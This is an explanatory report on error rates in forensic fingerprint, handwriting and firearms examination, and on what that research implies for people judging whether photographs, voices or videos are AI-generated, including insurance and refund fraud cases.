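# Forensic Examiner Error Rates and Human Judgment of Synthetic Media

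## What does a fingerprint examiner decide, and what does a judge of synthetic media decide?

Fingerprint and handwriting examiners compare marks by eye and give an opinion on who made them. They work in government laboratories or private practice, and courts hear their opinions as expert evidence. Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that an AI model, called the generator, has produced or substantially altered. Generators now produce pictures and voices that pass for recordings, so people with no forensic training, such as insurance staff, shopkeepers and jurors, have to decide whether an item is real.

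A fingerprint examiner makes a source comparison, deciding whether two samples came from the same person. A judge of synthetic media, meaning anyone who has to decide, in court or out of it, makes an authenticity judgment, deciding whether a single item is a genuine recording or text or was made by a machine. Either decision can cause another person to lose money or liberty. Researchers have tested examiners in large studies with known answers, so the examiners' record is an obvious place to look for guidance about judges of synthetic media. How much guidance it offers depends on whether the two groups do the same job.

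### Comparing two fingerprints

When a finger touches a surface, it leaves a copy of its fine ridges in sweat and oil. Examiners call such a trace at a crime scene a latent print, and they compare it with an exemplar, a clean print taken from a known person with ink or a scanner. The usual procedure is ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification), which the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) describes briefly.

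In the analysis step, the examiner decides whether a latent print, such as a smudged one on a window frame, is good enough to compare. If not, the examiner records "no value" and stops. Otherwise the examiner compares the latent print with the exemplar, looking at the overall pattern (a loop or a whorl, say), the flow of the ridges, and the small features where a ridge ends or splits, including their order and the number of ridges between them.

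Evaluation is harder because fingers press and smear, so two prints from one finger never look identical. *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions*, a 2023 draft from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' Standards Board, therefore separates dissimilarities from disagreements. A dissimilarity is any difference in how a feature looks, while a disagreement is a difference beyond the variation examiners expect between prints from one source. Examiners must judge where that expected variation ends. For verification, a second examiner analyses the pair independently, though laboratories may skip this step when the first conclusion was not an identification. Practice varies at every stage. OSAC, which drafts forensic standards in the United States, has mapped several ways laboratories carry out ACE-V and does not endorse all of them.

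*Friction Ridge Analysis and Comparison* (2025), one crime laboratory's procedure, lists three conclusions that the examiner can then report. An identification means the examiner sees enough matching detail to conclude that both prints came from the same source, and would not expect to find the same arrangement in a print from anyone else. An exclusion means the examiner sees enough disagreement to rule the source out. An inconclusive means the examiner has decided that the evidence does not support either conclusion. The exemplar may not show the right part of the finger, or the print may have come from a foot when nobody has taken prints of the suspect's feet. There may also be faint signs of both agreement and disagreement, with neither outweighing the other.

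Some laboratories use the word "inconclusive" more broadly than others. Under OSAC's *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions* (2018), an earlier proposal, an examiner who leaned towards a match without reaching an identification would report "support for same source". Under the 2023 draft, the same examiner would report "inconclusive with similarities". Anyone who counts inconclusives therefore needs to know which scale the examiners used. Under both the proposal and the draft, an identification is an opinion, never a fact, and an examiner may not support it by citing the number of comparisons in his or her career. The AAFS Standards Board published its finished standard in 2025.

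### Comparing two pieces of handwriting

Handwriting needs more preparation because nobody forms a letter the same way twice. *Forensic Handwriting Examination and Human Factors* (2021), by an expert group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convened, maps the process in detail. If the question is who signed a will, the examiner starts with the questioned signature, ideally before seeing any known writing or hearing about the case. The examiner checks whether the signature is an original and whether it contains enough complex writing to be useful, which a few tick marks would not.

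The examiner then turns to the known samples, which can be everyday writing, such as old cheques and diaries, or writing the person produces from dictation. Dictation produces the right words but gives the writer a chance to disguise their handwriting. The examiner needs a fair amount of material to work out the writer's natural range of variation, and textbooks recommend minimums ranging from six to twenty signatures. The examiner then compares like with like, such as signatures with signatures and capitals with capitals. For any similarities, the examiner asks how often one person's writing would agree this closely with itself, and how often two people's writing would do so, either by chance or because one was copying the other.

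Because handwriting can be copied, handwriting examiners face a problem somewhat like that of judging synthetic media. They have to consider forgery, and on a photocopy they also look for signs of cutting and pasting. Words that overlay each other exactly are suspicious, because natural writing varies. In that check the examiner is judging authenticity, but has specimens of the real writing for comparison.

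The final opinion is usually more finely graded than a fingerprint conclusion. A common scale has five levels: identification, probably did write, inconclusive, probably did not write, and elimination. Another has nine, and NIST found scales ranging from three to thirteen levels. A colleague may then review the work or repeat the examination, depending on the laboratory's policy.

### Judging one photograph

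Insurers routinely pay for damage they have seen only in photographs. The British insurer Aviva has reported more claims supported by AI-generated images, particularly in motor insurance, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M*. Shops have the same problem with refunds. Song (2026), in *AI Refund Scam*, described a Los Angeles pizzeria whose customer sent in an AI-generated picture of a burnt pizza.

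A claims handler may have to judge a photograph of a dented car door with only a paragraph from the claimant and no access to the car. The handler looks for roughly the same flaws that Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, listed for participants in an experiment on similar photographs: odd textures, shadows that do not fit the light, faulty edges, garbled lettering, impossible perspective, and content that defies common sense. The list also included "Intuitive, hard to explain". Participants answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", and could not zoom in because many claims and dispute websites do not allow it.

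An insurance claims handler can't give "unsure" as a final decision on payment, so a handler who has doubts needs more evidence. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's note, lists what insurers can ask for: several photographs from different angles with an object for scale, the original file, a live video call in which the handler directs the camera, or a visit. It also shows how AI editing can turn a real photograph of minor damage into one of serious damage. In such a case the car and the claim are genuine, and only the extent of the damage is false. Deciding whether the photograph is real or synthetic therefore doesn't settle how much the insurer should pay.

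A person judging whether an image is synthetic sometimes knows the object it shows. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (Xiao 肖, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, describes a clothes seller who agreed to refund a customer if the customer first cut up the garment. The customer's photograph showed a neat saw-toothed cut, and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. The seller knew her stock and saw at once that something was wrong. An AI tool also suggested that the image was synthetic. The customer backed down when she listed the faults but applied for the refund again the next day, and the platform paid it over her objection.

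A trained analyst would do much more. Scientific American's *The new forensic science of proving what’s real* describes an imaginary specialist in 2030 who receives a video of a shooting. She checks that the file is unaltered since the police logged it, looks for a provenance record (data attached to a file that documents its origin and edits), searches for watermarks, runs a detector and examines the video frame by frame. In the later, decisive steps, she compares the scene with other footage from the same camera, then goes to the alley, measures the camera's height and angle, and calculates that the gunman was taller than the accused. Much of her work, like the seller's, is finding something to compare the item with.

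### Two samples or one

A fingerprint examiner compares two samples and weighs whether they came from the same source or different sources. The claims handler has only one picture to compare with a general memory of what photographs look like. If the picture is synthetic, it could have come from any generator, including one released last week. Tan and colleagues used six generators from five companies for their test images, and warned that clues which used to be reliable, such as distorted text, are becoming less so. Different people's fingerprints don't become harder to tell apart in this way from one year to the next.

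Matching detail in two clear prints is positive evidence that they came from the same source, but a photograph offers little positive evidence that it is real. A glaring fault may show that a machine made it, but a lack of faults supports "real" only to the extent that current generators still leave them. Even a fault can mislead, because ordinary photographs also have blur, bad light and compression damage.

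Voice laboratories now face both questions. In *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes explain that the traditional task is to compare a questioned recording with a known speaker's and judge whether the same person made both. The newer task is to judge whether the known speaker made the questioned recording or whether it is a clone. The researchers recorded 16 speakers of four varieties of English and planned to make two kinds of clone with the commercial service ElevenLabs, one from written text and one by converting one speaker's voice into another's, to find features that distinguish the real voice from the copy.

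The analyst may have a good reference sample in both tasks, but it is less useful in the second. A close resemblance to the suspect's voice is strong evidence when the alternative is some other man, but not when the alternative is a clone of the suspect, which would also sound like him. The analyst then has to search for whatever the cloning software fails to reproduce. Wormald and colleagues acknowledge that forensic laboratories lack robust procedures for doing this. The handler with the car door has an even harder task, because there is no earlier picture of the dent to compare with the new one.

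### Four errors

Each task allows two errors.

| Task | Truth | Verdict | Name of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source comparison | Different sources | Same source | False match |
| Source comparison | Same source | Different sources | Missed match |
| Authenticity judgment | Genuine | Synthetic | False alarm |
| Authenticity judgment | Synthetic | Genuine | Miss |

A false match can put an innocent person in prison. In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, from Oregon, because its examiners had matched him to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings, which had killed 193 people two months earlier. He had no connection with the attack, and the FBI later apologised. A missed match can leave a guilty person free and someone else under suspicion.

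A false alarm discredits genuine evidence. An honest claimant is refused payment and perhaps accused of fraud, so Debevoise cautions insurers against overcorrecting. A miss allows fraud to succeed. Xiao reports that a court in Hunan province convicted a man who had used AI to fake pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, obtained more than 100 refunds from sellers on goods worth over 16,000 yuan, and resold the fruit.

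Fingerprint examiners have a fairly clear idea of which error is worse, because an identification usually points at a suspect. In judgments of authenticity, the worse error depends on the item. Calling a genuine alibi video fake (a false alarm) may convict an innocent person, and so may calling a fabricated recording of a crime real (a miss). A general rule of "when in doubt, call it real" would therefore protect the person with the alibi but endanger the person in the fabricated recording.

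### Sensitivity and criterion

A plain percentage of correct answers hides which of the two errors a person tends to make. Psychologists therefore use two measures from signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items that the judge calls synthetic, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the judge calls synthetic. Z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

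d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

The formulas are based on a model in which every item gives the judge some impression of fakeness. Impressions of genuine items form one bell curve, and impressions of synthetic items form another that overlaps it but is centred on a higher value. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, so a d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell the two classes apart. The criterion, c, is how far the judge's cutoff for answering "synthetic" lies from the midpoint between the centres. With hits and false alarms defined as above, a positive c means that the judge leans towards answering "real", and a negative c means a leaning towards "synthetic".

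Suppose two claims handlers each look at 100 synthetic and 100 genuine photographs. The first calls 80 of the synthetic photographs and 20 of the genuine ones synthetic. Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. The second calls only 60 of the synthetic photographs and 8 of the genuine ones synthetic. Z(0.60) is 0.25 and Z(0.08) is −1.41, so d′ is 1.66 and c is 0.58. The similar d′ values mean that the two handlers are almost equally good at telling synthetic photographs from genuine ones. The second handler's higher c means that he or she needs more evidence before calling a photograph synthetic, and so misses 40 synthetic photographs while the first misses 20. Training in spotting fakes would be the wrong remedy for those extra misses, but an instruction about how much evidence to require might work.

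The same arithmetic applies to fingerprints, with correct identifications as hits and false matches as false alarms. But it doesn't account for "inconclusive" or "unsure" answers. Tan and colleagues left the "unsure" answers out of these calculations and reported them separately. That is reasonable, but a judge who answers "unsure" on every hard item will appear better at telling real from synthetic media than one who attempts them all. The formulas also leave out the base rate, the share of incoming items that are synthetic, which is needed to calculate how often a verdict of "synthetic" will be right.

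### Why examiners look like a precedent

Fingerprint examiners judge by eye, and researchers have tested them at scale, mainly through black-box studies. In these studies, researchers give examiners pairs of prints with known answers and score their conclusions without asking how they reached them. The pairs are either mated (from the same source) or nonmated (from different sources).

Pressure from the courts and one notorious mistake led to these studies. In 1993 the US Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors a trial judge may consider before admitting scientific testimony. In 2006, two years after the Mayfield arrest, an FBI review committee recommended black-box testing. The study that the FBI and the non-profit Noblis published in 2011 covered 17,121 decisions by 169 examiners. According to the National Institute of Justice, the examiners did not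 know the answers, the researchers did not know which examiner had made which decision, and some prints had no mate in the set, so nobody could find matches by elimination.

The resulting error rates for trained specialists don't show that untrained people err at least as often when judging synthetic media, because the tasks differ. The test design is easier to borrow, since anyone can show people genuine and synthetic items with known answers and count both kinds of error. But whoever builds the test has to choose which generators to include, and the error rates apply only to those.

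## How often are trained examiners wrong, and can the figures be trusted?

In large tests with known answers, fingerprint examiners have linked prints from different people in roughly 0.1% to 3% of comparisons, and have wrongly excluded the true source in roughly 4% to 10%. Handwriting examiners have had a false match rate of 3.1% and a missed match rate of 1.1%. American judges often rely on such figures when they decide whether to admit an examiner's testimony. Some statisticians think judges shouldn't, because the figures depend on who took the test, who finished it, which pairs the researchers chose, and how they scored the answer "inconclusive".

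### The FBI-Noblis fingerprint study

For *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues combined 356 latent prints from 21 people with exemplars to make 744 pairs, 520 mated and 224 nonmated. They randomly assigned about 100 pairs to each of 169 examiners, who had several weeks to finish. The examiners used software that followed the usual steps, showing the latent print before the exemplar, and they could not return to an earlier pair. The researchers deliberately included poor prints, and they chose nonmated exemplars from searches of the FBI's fingerprint database so that the prints in each nonmated pair would look alike.

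The examiners answered "no value" in 23% of their decisions. When they considered a latent print good enough for an identification, they made 6 false matches in 4,083 comparisons of nonmated pairs (0.1%) and 450 missed matches in 5,969 comparisons of mated pairs (7.5%).

Five examiners made the six false matches, and no two made the same one. On five of the six pairs, a large majority of the other examiners who saw the pair correctly excluded it. The examiners who made the errors rated only two of the six comparisons as difficult, so their difficulty ratings would have been a poor way to catch the mistakes. The surface seems to have mattered more. Four of the five latent prints came from galvanised metal that technicians had treated with glue vapour and light grey powder, which often made the ridges light where examiners expect them to be dark.

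Missed matches were far more widespread, with some 85% of the examiners making at least one. Yet 65% of participants said they were unaware of having wrongly excluded anyone since their training. Many laboratories don't verify exclusions, so an examiner in casework may never hear about such a mistake. Ulery and colleagues also point out that examiners work in a culture that treats false matches as the more serious error. In signal detection terms, examiners set a strict criterion for declaring a match and accept more missed matches and inconclusives as a result.

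### Miami-Dade and the problem of clerical errors

The Miami-Dade police tested 109 examiners from 76 law enforcement agencies on 80 latent prints (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014, *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*). The examiners compared each latent print with the finger and palm prints of three people, which resembles a case with several suspects more closely than comparing a single pair does. The missed-match rate was again 7.5%, but the false-match rate was 3.0%, about twenty times the FBI-Noblis figure.

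The 3.0% figure comes from 42 false matches. Pacheco and colleagues thought many of these were clerical errors, as when an examiner finds the right finger but writes down the wrong name, but they couldn't be sure. An older exercise suggests that counting clerical errors can greatly change the error rate. In *A Report of Latent Print Examiner Accuracy During Comparison Training Exercises*, Wertheim, Langenburg and Moenssens (2006) collected 5,861 identifications from 92 people with more than a year's experience. Sixty-one were wrong, and the researchers attributed 59 of these to clerical errors. The error rate was therefore about 1% with clerical errors included and 0.03% without them.

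A researcher studying how well people see ridges has good reason to exclude slips, but a defendant does not, because a slip can implicate the wrong person just as a misreading can. The Miami-Dade figure is probably too high as a measure of perception, but it may be a fair measure of how often examiners' conclusions are wrong before anyone checks them.

### Why database searches produce harder pairs

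Detectives may find a suspect through a witness or a car registration. If that suspect is innocent, his fingerprints are those of an arbitrary stranger and will usually differ plainly from the latent print. A database search instead compares the latent print with every finger on file and returns the most similar ones. If the person who left the print isn't on file, the top results are the strangers' prints that the algorithm rated most similar. At the time of the 2011 study, the FBI's database covered 58 million people, or 580 million fingers.

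Since 2011, databases have grown and search algorithms have improved. A larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike, and a better algorithm is more likely to put it at the top of the list. FBI Laboratory and Noblis' *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), a call for volunteers, says the reason for a new test is that the FBI's newer system might be sending examiners harder comparisons than the old one did. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites work by Clothier and colleagues in which facial examiners were less accurate with candidate lists from newer face-matching software than with lists from older software, whether or not the right person was on the list.

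For *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 156 examiners 100 fingerprint pairs, 80 nonmated and 20 mated, all from searches of the newer system. According to To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, the researchers didn't tell the examiners the proportions, and received 11,394 answers on nonmated pairs and 2,830 on mated ones.

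Of all answers on nonmated pairs, 0.2% were false matches, 69.8% were correct exclusions, 12.9% were inconclusive and 17.2% were "no value". Of all answers on mated pairs, 62.6% were correct identifications, 4.2% were missed matches, 17.5% were inconclusive and 15.8% were "no value". Excluding "no value" answers, as in the 2011 figures, raises the missed-match rate to 5.0% and leaves the false-match rate at about 0.2%.

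One participant made most of the false matches. The overall rate, rounded to 0.2%, implies between 18 and 28 false matches, so this person made at least 10 on about 80 nonmated pairs, a rate above 10%. The other 155 examiners together had a rate close to the 0.1% reported in 2011. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of an increase, and suggested that agencies' precautions for database searches may be working. That seems fair, but a defendant has one examiner, whose error rate may be far above the average, as this participant's was.

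The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions* summarises a study of palm prints by Eldridge and colleagues, in which 226 examiners had a false-match rate of 0.7% and a missed-match rate of 9.5%. Here again, examiners guarded against false matches by accepting more missed ones.

### Handwriting

Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, ran the largest test of handwriting examiners so far. They made 180 comparison sets, 78 mated (same writer) and 102 nonmated (different writers), each with one questioned sample and up to five samples from a known writer. To find nonmated writers with similar hands, they used laypeople's judgments and a computer program, then examiners on the research team discarded the easy sets. The 86 participants had about ten months for 100 comparisons each, and didn't know what share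 was mated. None of the samples were signatures, and as far as the researchers knew none were disguised, so the results are weak evidence of how well examiners would detect a forged will.

The participants gave 7,196 answers. The researchers set aside 620 answers to repeated sets and scored the rest, 3,713 on nonmated sets and 2,863 on mated ones. On nonmated sets, participants wrongly concluded that the known writer had written the questioned sample 114 times (3.1%), and wrongly said "probably written" another 4.8% of the time. On mated sets, they wrongly ruled out the writer 32 times (1.1%) and wrongly said "probably not written" another 2.1% of the time.

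Handwriting examiners made false matches more often than they missed true ones, the reverse of the fingerprint results. They find it hard to rule a writer out because an unfamiliar letter shape may only mean that the known samples don't show the writer's full range. Even on nonmated sets, only 29.6% of answers were definite eliminations.

Ten of the nonmated sets paired the writing of twins. The false-match rate was 8.7% on these and 2.5% on the others. Eighteen participants made 23 false matches on one of the twin sets, counting repeats, and rated the comparison "easy" or "very easy" in 19 of the 23 cases. Nearly half of all participants made at least one false match, but eight people made 61 of the 114.

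| Study | Samples | Examiners | False matches | Missed matches | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues, 2011 | Fingerprints | 169 | 0.1% | 7.5% | Comparisons |
| Pacheco and colleagues, 2014 | Fingerprints and palm prints | 109 | 3.0% | 7.5% | Comparisons |
| Hicklin and colleagues, 2022 | Handwriting | 86 | 3.1% | 1.1% | All answers |
| Hicklin and colleagues, 2025 | Fingerprints | 156 | 0.2% | 4.2% | All answers |

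Longer training made handwriting examiners more cautious and seems to have given them a better sense of when not to commit to an answer. The researchers compared 63 participants who had at least two years of supervised training, and hadn't testified during it, with 23 who had trained for less time, taught themselves or testified before they finished. The less trained group gave a definite answer 60% of the time and the better trained group 35%. As a result, the less trained examiners were right more often and wrong more often. When they said that the known writer had written the sample, they were correct 89.6% of the time, against 95.2% for the better trained group. The five participants with the highest false-match rates were all in the less trained group.

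Years on the job, as opposed to training, had no clear effect. Hicklin and colleagues found no support for a link between experience and performance in handwriting, and Ulery and colleagues found no significant correlation between experience and missed matches in fingerprints. In the Miami-Dade study, though, more experienced examiners made fewer false matches.

### Experts and laypeople

Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) criticize several aspects of fingerprint research in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, but they accept that experts consistently do better than laypeople, especially when two very similar prints come from different people. The size of the gap is less clear because few studies give both groups the same prints.

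*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* provides a rough comparison. In this experiment, people acting as fingerprint examiners declared a match on 56% of matching trials and 20% of nonmatching ones, averaged over two procedures, one of which mixed the suspect's print with prints from other people. Those figures give a d′ of about 1.0. If inconclusives count as failures to declare a match, examiners in the 2011 study declared a match on 61% of mated comparisons and 0.15% of nonmated ones, for a d′ of about 3.3.

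Real and mock examiners found a similar share of the true matches, but the mock examiners made over a hundred times as many false ones. The real examiners also set a stricter criterion (a c of 1.3 against 0.3). The two groups saw different prints, though, and many of the 2011 prints were deliberately hard, so these numbers show the direction of the difference more reliably than its size.

In handwriting, Hicklin and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Kam and colleagues that compared professionals with laypeople. The laypeople tended to "overmatch", finding many of the true matches but also declaring many false ones. Less trained examiners in 2022 differed from better trained ones in the same direction. In both fields, then, a good part of the expert's advantage comes from not declaring a match when two things are only similar.

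### Would an examiner give the same answer twice?

Repeatability means that one examiner gives the same answer to the same samples on two occasions, and reproducibility means that two examiners agree with each other. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 participants from the 2011 study about seven months later, giving each of them 25 pairs from the first test without telling them the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and mostly changed the rest to "inconclusive". The retest included four of the earlier false matches, and the examiners repeated none of them, but they did repeat 30% of their missed matches.

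Handwriting examiners gave their conclusions on a five-level scale. They repeated 68% of their own conclusions exactly and stayed within one level of their earlier answer 92% of the time. Two examiners agreed exactly only 40.4% of the time, but were within one level of each other 84.5% of the time. The exact-match figures understate the examiners' consistency, because most disagreement was about how strongly to state a conclusion. One examiner said "written" and another "not written" in only 1.2% of the paired answers.

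The two fields differed in how often examiners repeated their false matches. Handwriting examiners saw 20 of their false matches a second time and repeated 8, of which 7 involved twins. Some handwriting errors therefore come from the samples, which will mislead the same examiner again and may mislead a colleague. The fingerprint false matches in the FBI-Noblis study look more like lapses, although four cases are weak evidence. In Miami-Dade, examiners who saw their earlier false matches again repeated about 31% of them. How many of these errors a second examiner can catch depends on whether they come from lapses or from the samples.

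Examiners often changed their minds about "inconclusive" as well. Handwriting examiners generally didn't repeat that answer, and Miami-Dade examiners repeated it about half the time, even when comparing the same print with the correct source. In the 2011 study, 23% of decisions on mated pairs were not identifications when at least one other examiner had correctly identified the same pair. Ulery and colleagues attributed much of this to borderline cases. Examiners have no numerical threshold for "enough detail", so two competent people can see the same ridges and disagree about whether they are sufficient.

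### Scoring the inconclusives

When examiners answer "inconclusive" this often, the published error rate depends heavily on how the researchers score it. Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, reproduce the full counts from the 2011 study. For latent prints that examiners considered good enough for an identification, the counts were:

| Answer | Nonmated pairs | Mated pairs |
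|---|---|---|
| Identification | 6 | 3,663 |
| Inconclusive | 455 | 1,856 |
| Exclusion | 3,622 | 450 |
| Total | 4,083 | 5,969 |

The published rates keep the inconclusives in the total and don't count them as errors, which in effect marks them as correct. The alternatives are to leave them out altogether or to count every one of them as an error:

| Treatment of inconclusives | False-match rate | Missed-match rate |
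|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 ÷ 4,083 = 0.15% | 450 ÷ 5,969 = 7.5% |
| Left out | 6 ÷ 3,628 = 0.17% | 450 ÷ 4,113 = 10.9% |
| Errors | 461 ÷ 4,083 = 11.3% | 2,306 ÷ 5,969 = 38.6% |

Leaving the inconclusives out barely changes the false-match rate, but counting them as errors makes it about 77 times higher. Luby and Kadane (2025) made the same calculations in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* for a wider set, including latent prints that examiners thought good enough only to exclude someone. With inconclusives counted as errors, the error rates in that set were 21% on nonmated pairs and 55% on mated pairs.

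The critics' best argument is that the published method rewards examiners for avoiding decisions. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" to everything would have an error rate of zero. One examiner in the 2011 study came close to this, wrongly excluding no mated pairs but identifying only 16% of them and correctly excluding just 5% of the nonmated pairs. Swofford and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, summarise a proposal by Dror and Langenburg that examiners shouldn't be allowed to answer "inconclusive" when a print contains enough information for a decision, because it gives them an easy way to avoid making one. The suspicion also has some historical basis, since Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, cite court testimony that a major provider of proficiency tests stopped counting inconclusives as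 errors in about 1998, apparently in part because of high error rates in ballistics.

Defenders reply that an inconclusive makes no claim about the source, so it can't be wrong about the source. Some prints contain too little detail to support a conclusion, and researchers deliberately include them in tests. Counting "inconclusive" as an error on such a print would penalise the examiner for the right answer and encourage guessing. Arkes and Koehler have argued that inconclusives may be left out of error rates. Swofford and colleagues object more generally to using a pair of error rates, which suits a test with two possible answers, because examiners have at least three.

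Luby and Kadane try to settle how much of the blame belongs to the examiners. Suppose that eight people take a test of four items and a quarter of all their answers are inconclusive. If two of the people answered "inconclusive" to everything and the other six never did, the cause is those two people. If everyone answered "inconclusive" to one item and to no other, the cause is the item. Real results lie somewhere in between, so Luby and Kadane measure how much the inconclusive rate varies from examiner to examiner and how much it varies from item to item. They then attribute to the examiners the share

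r = examiner variance ÷ (examiner variance + item variance).

In the 2011 fingerprint data, r was 0.065 for mated pairs and 0.155 for nonmated pairs, so the prints explain most of the inconclusives. Luby and Kadane propose counting only the share r of inconclusives as errors. They also treat "no value" answers as inconclusive, and get error rates of about 9% on mated pairs and 5% on nonmated pairs. This is a sensible compromise, but it can't be used to identify which inconclusives were unjustified, and a different choice of prints would change r.

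Which error rate matters depends on what it is used for. If an examiner has declared a match, the court needs to know how often examiners declare matches on nonmated and on mated pairs. In the 2011 study, they declared a match on 0.15% of nonmated comparisons and 61% of mated ones. An inconclusive counts here only as a failure to declare a match, so the usual scoring of inconclusives does little harm. For an innocent suspect who hopes to be cleared, the relevant figure is how often examiners exclude nonmated pairs, and inconclusives matter a great deal to that figure. If researchers publish all the counts, nobody needs to choose a single error rate.

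### Bullets

The argument over inconclusives is fiercest in firearms examination, where examiners compare the marks guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 volunteers on 8,640 comparisons. Luby and Kadane found that examiners reached no conclusion on 66% of the bullet comparisons when the bullets came from different guns and 22% when they came from the same gun. In the fingerprint study, examiners reached no conclusion less often on nonmated pairs (29%) than on mated pairs (63%), counting "no value" answers.

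Laboratory policy explains some of this. The FBI doesn't let its examiners exclude a gun because of fine differences in the marks unless they have access to a firearm of the same make and model, and other laboratories may have the same rule. Luby and Kadane therefore separated the examiners who had made such an exclusion from those who never had. Among those who had, the false-match rate on bullets was 0.8% with inconclusives counted as correct, 1.8% with them left out and 58% with them counted as errors. Among those who never had, the rates were 0.4%, 100% and 100%. The 100% with inconclusives left out is an artefact, since false matches were the only definite answers these examiners ever gave when the guns were different.

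The same method attributes 74% of the inconclusives on different guns to the examiners, at least among those who made exclusions, compared with 15.5% for nonmated fingerprints. The fingerprint error rates are therefore more reliable than the firearms rates. Firearms examiners call two thirds of different-gun comparisons inconclusive, and much of that depends on the examiner, so an error rate below 1% is a poor measure of how well they can tell guns apart.

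### Who took the tests, and who finished them

Khan and Carriquiry, statisticians at Iowa State University and its Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), object to the published rates for a reason unrelated to inconclusives. They argue that every black-box study to date has relied on volunteers, who in many fields differ from people who don't take part. Some researchers narrow the group further. Monson and colleagues, for example, admitted only members of the main professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories in the United States, and excluded the FBI's own staff. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts who had appeared in American court materials and found that only 38% were both members of the association and public employees. They acknowledge that their 60 weren't a representative sample either. Still, accredited laboratories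 have to test their examiners, so it is reasonable to suspect that those examiners make fewer errors than the experts the study left out.

Ulery and colleagues had answered part of this in advance. There is no list of all the fingerprint examiners in the United States from which to draw a random sample, so they accepted practising examiners from across the field. Some took part because their employers encouraged or required them to. Most were experienced and 83% were certified, but certified examiners missed about as many matches as the others, and experience made no significant difference. A surplus of well-qualified volunteers therefore wouldn't, by itself, explain the results. The retest offers a little more evidence, since the 72 people who came back had a higher missed-match rate in the first test (8.8%) than those who didn't (6.4%). Volunteers could still differ in ways that no questionnaire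 recorded, such as conscientiousness, and six false matches are too few to show whether certification or experience affects that error.

Missing answers can also distort error rates. If examiners drop out for reasons unrelated to their ability, the error rate becomes less precise but not biased. But if weaker examiners leave more questions blank, the published rate will be too low. Khan and Carriquiry found evidence in data from two black-box studies that examiners who made a disproportionate number of errors also skipped a disproportionate number of items. Their simulations suggest that ignoring this pattern could lead to gross underestimates of error rates.

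Missing answers matter more in some studies than in others. In the main part of the 2011 study, the researchers removed only 27 of 16,900 answers, because of data entry errors and duplicates. About 9% of the assigned answers were missing in the 2025 study, and about 16% in the handwriting study. Suppose the missing answers on nonmated pairs in 2025 would have contained false matches at ten times the observed rate, or 2%. The overall rate would then rise from 0.2% to just under 0.4%. A court should hear about that near doubling, but the error would still be rare. For handwriting, the same tenfold assumption would raise the false-match rate from about 3% to more than 7%.

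Even with no missing answers, the published margins of error are too narrow. In the 2011 study, each examiner judged many pairs and many examiners judged each pair, so the 4,083 comparisons weren't independent. If they had been, six false matches would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.05% to 0.3%. When Hendricks and Neumann reanalysed the study with a method that allows for this dependence, their estimates for examiners as a group broadly agreed with the originals, but the uncertainty was much larger.

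The uncertainty is greater for any one examiner. Examiners in the 2011 study saw an average of 33 nonmated pairs each, and 164 of the 169 made no false match. Someone with a true false-match rate of 9% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none in 33 pairs, so a clean result on a test of that length can't distinguish an excellent examiner from a fairly dangerous one.

### Tests and casework

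Participants in these studies know they are being tested. Quigley-McBride and Blackall cite evidence that this may make forensic examiners more reluctant to declare a match, which would lower the false-match rate and raise the number of missed matches and inconclusive results. Ulery and colleagues said that testing examiners without their knowledge would be ideal. But they doubted it was practical for agencies that mostly examine physical evidence, because adding an invented item to a real case could disrupt the record of who had handled the evidence.

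The choice of pairs can raise or lower the rates. Examiners identified 32% of the mated pairs they saw in 2011 and 63% in 2025, probably more because the prints differed than because examiners had improved. Most of the 2011 participants who answered a survey considered the prints representative of casework, and 80% of the handwriting examiners found the test about as difficult as their usual work. But Quigley-McBride and Blackall argue that the prints in such studies tend to be better than those from crime scenes, and that examiners now encounter close nonmatches more and more often. They cite research in which the false-match rate rose above 18% under some conditions.

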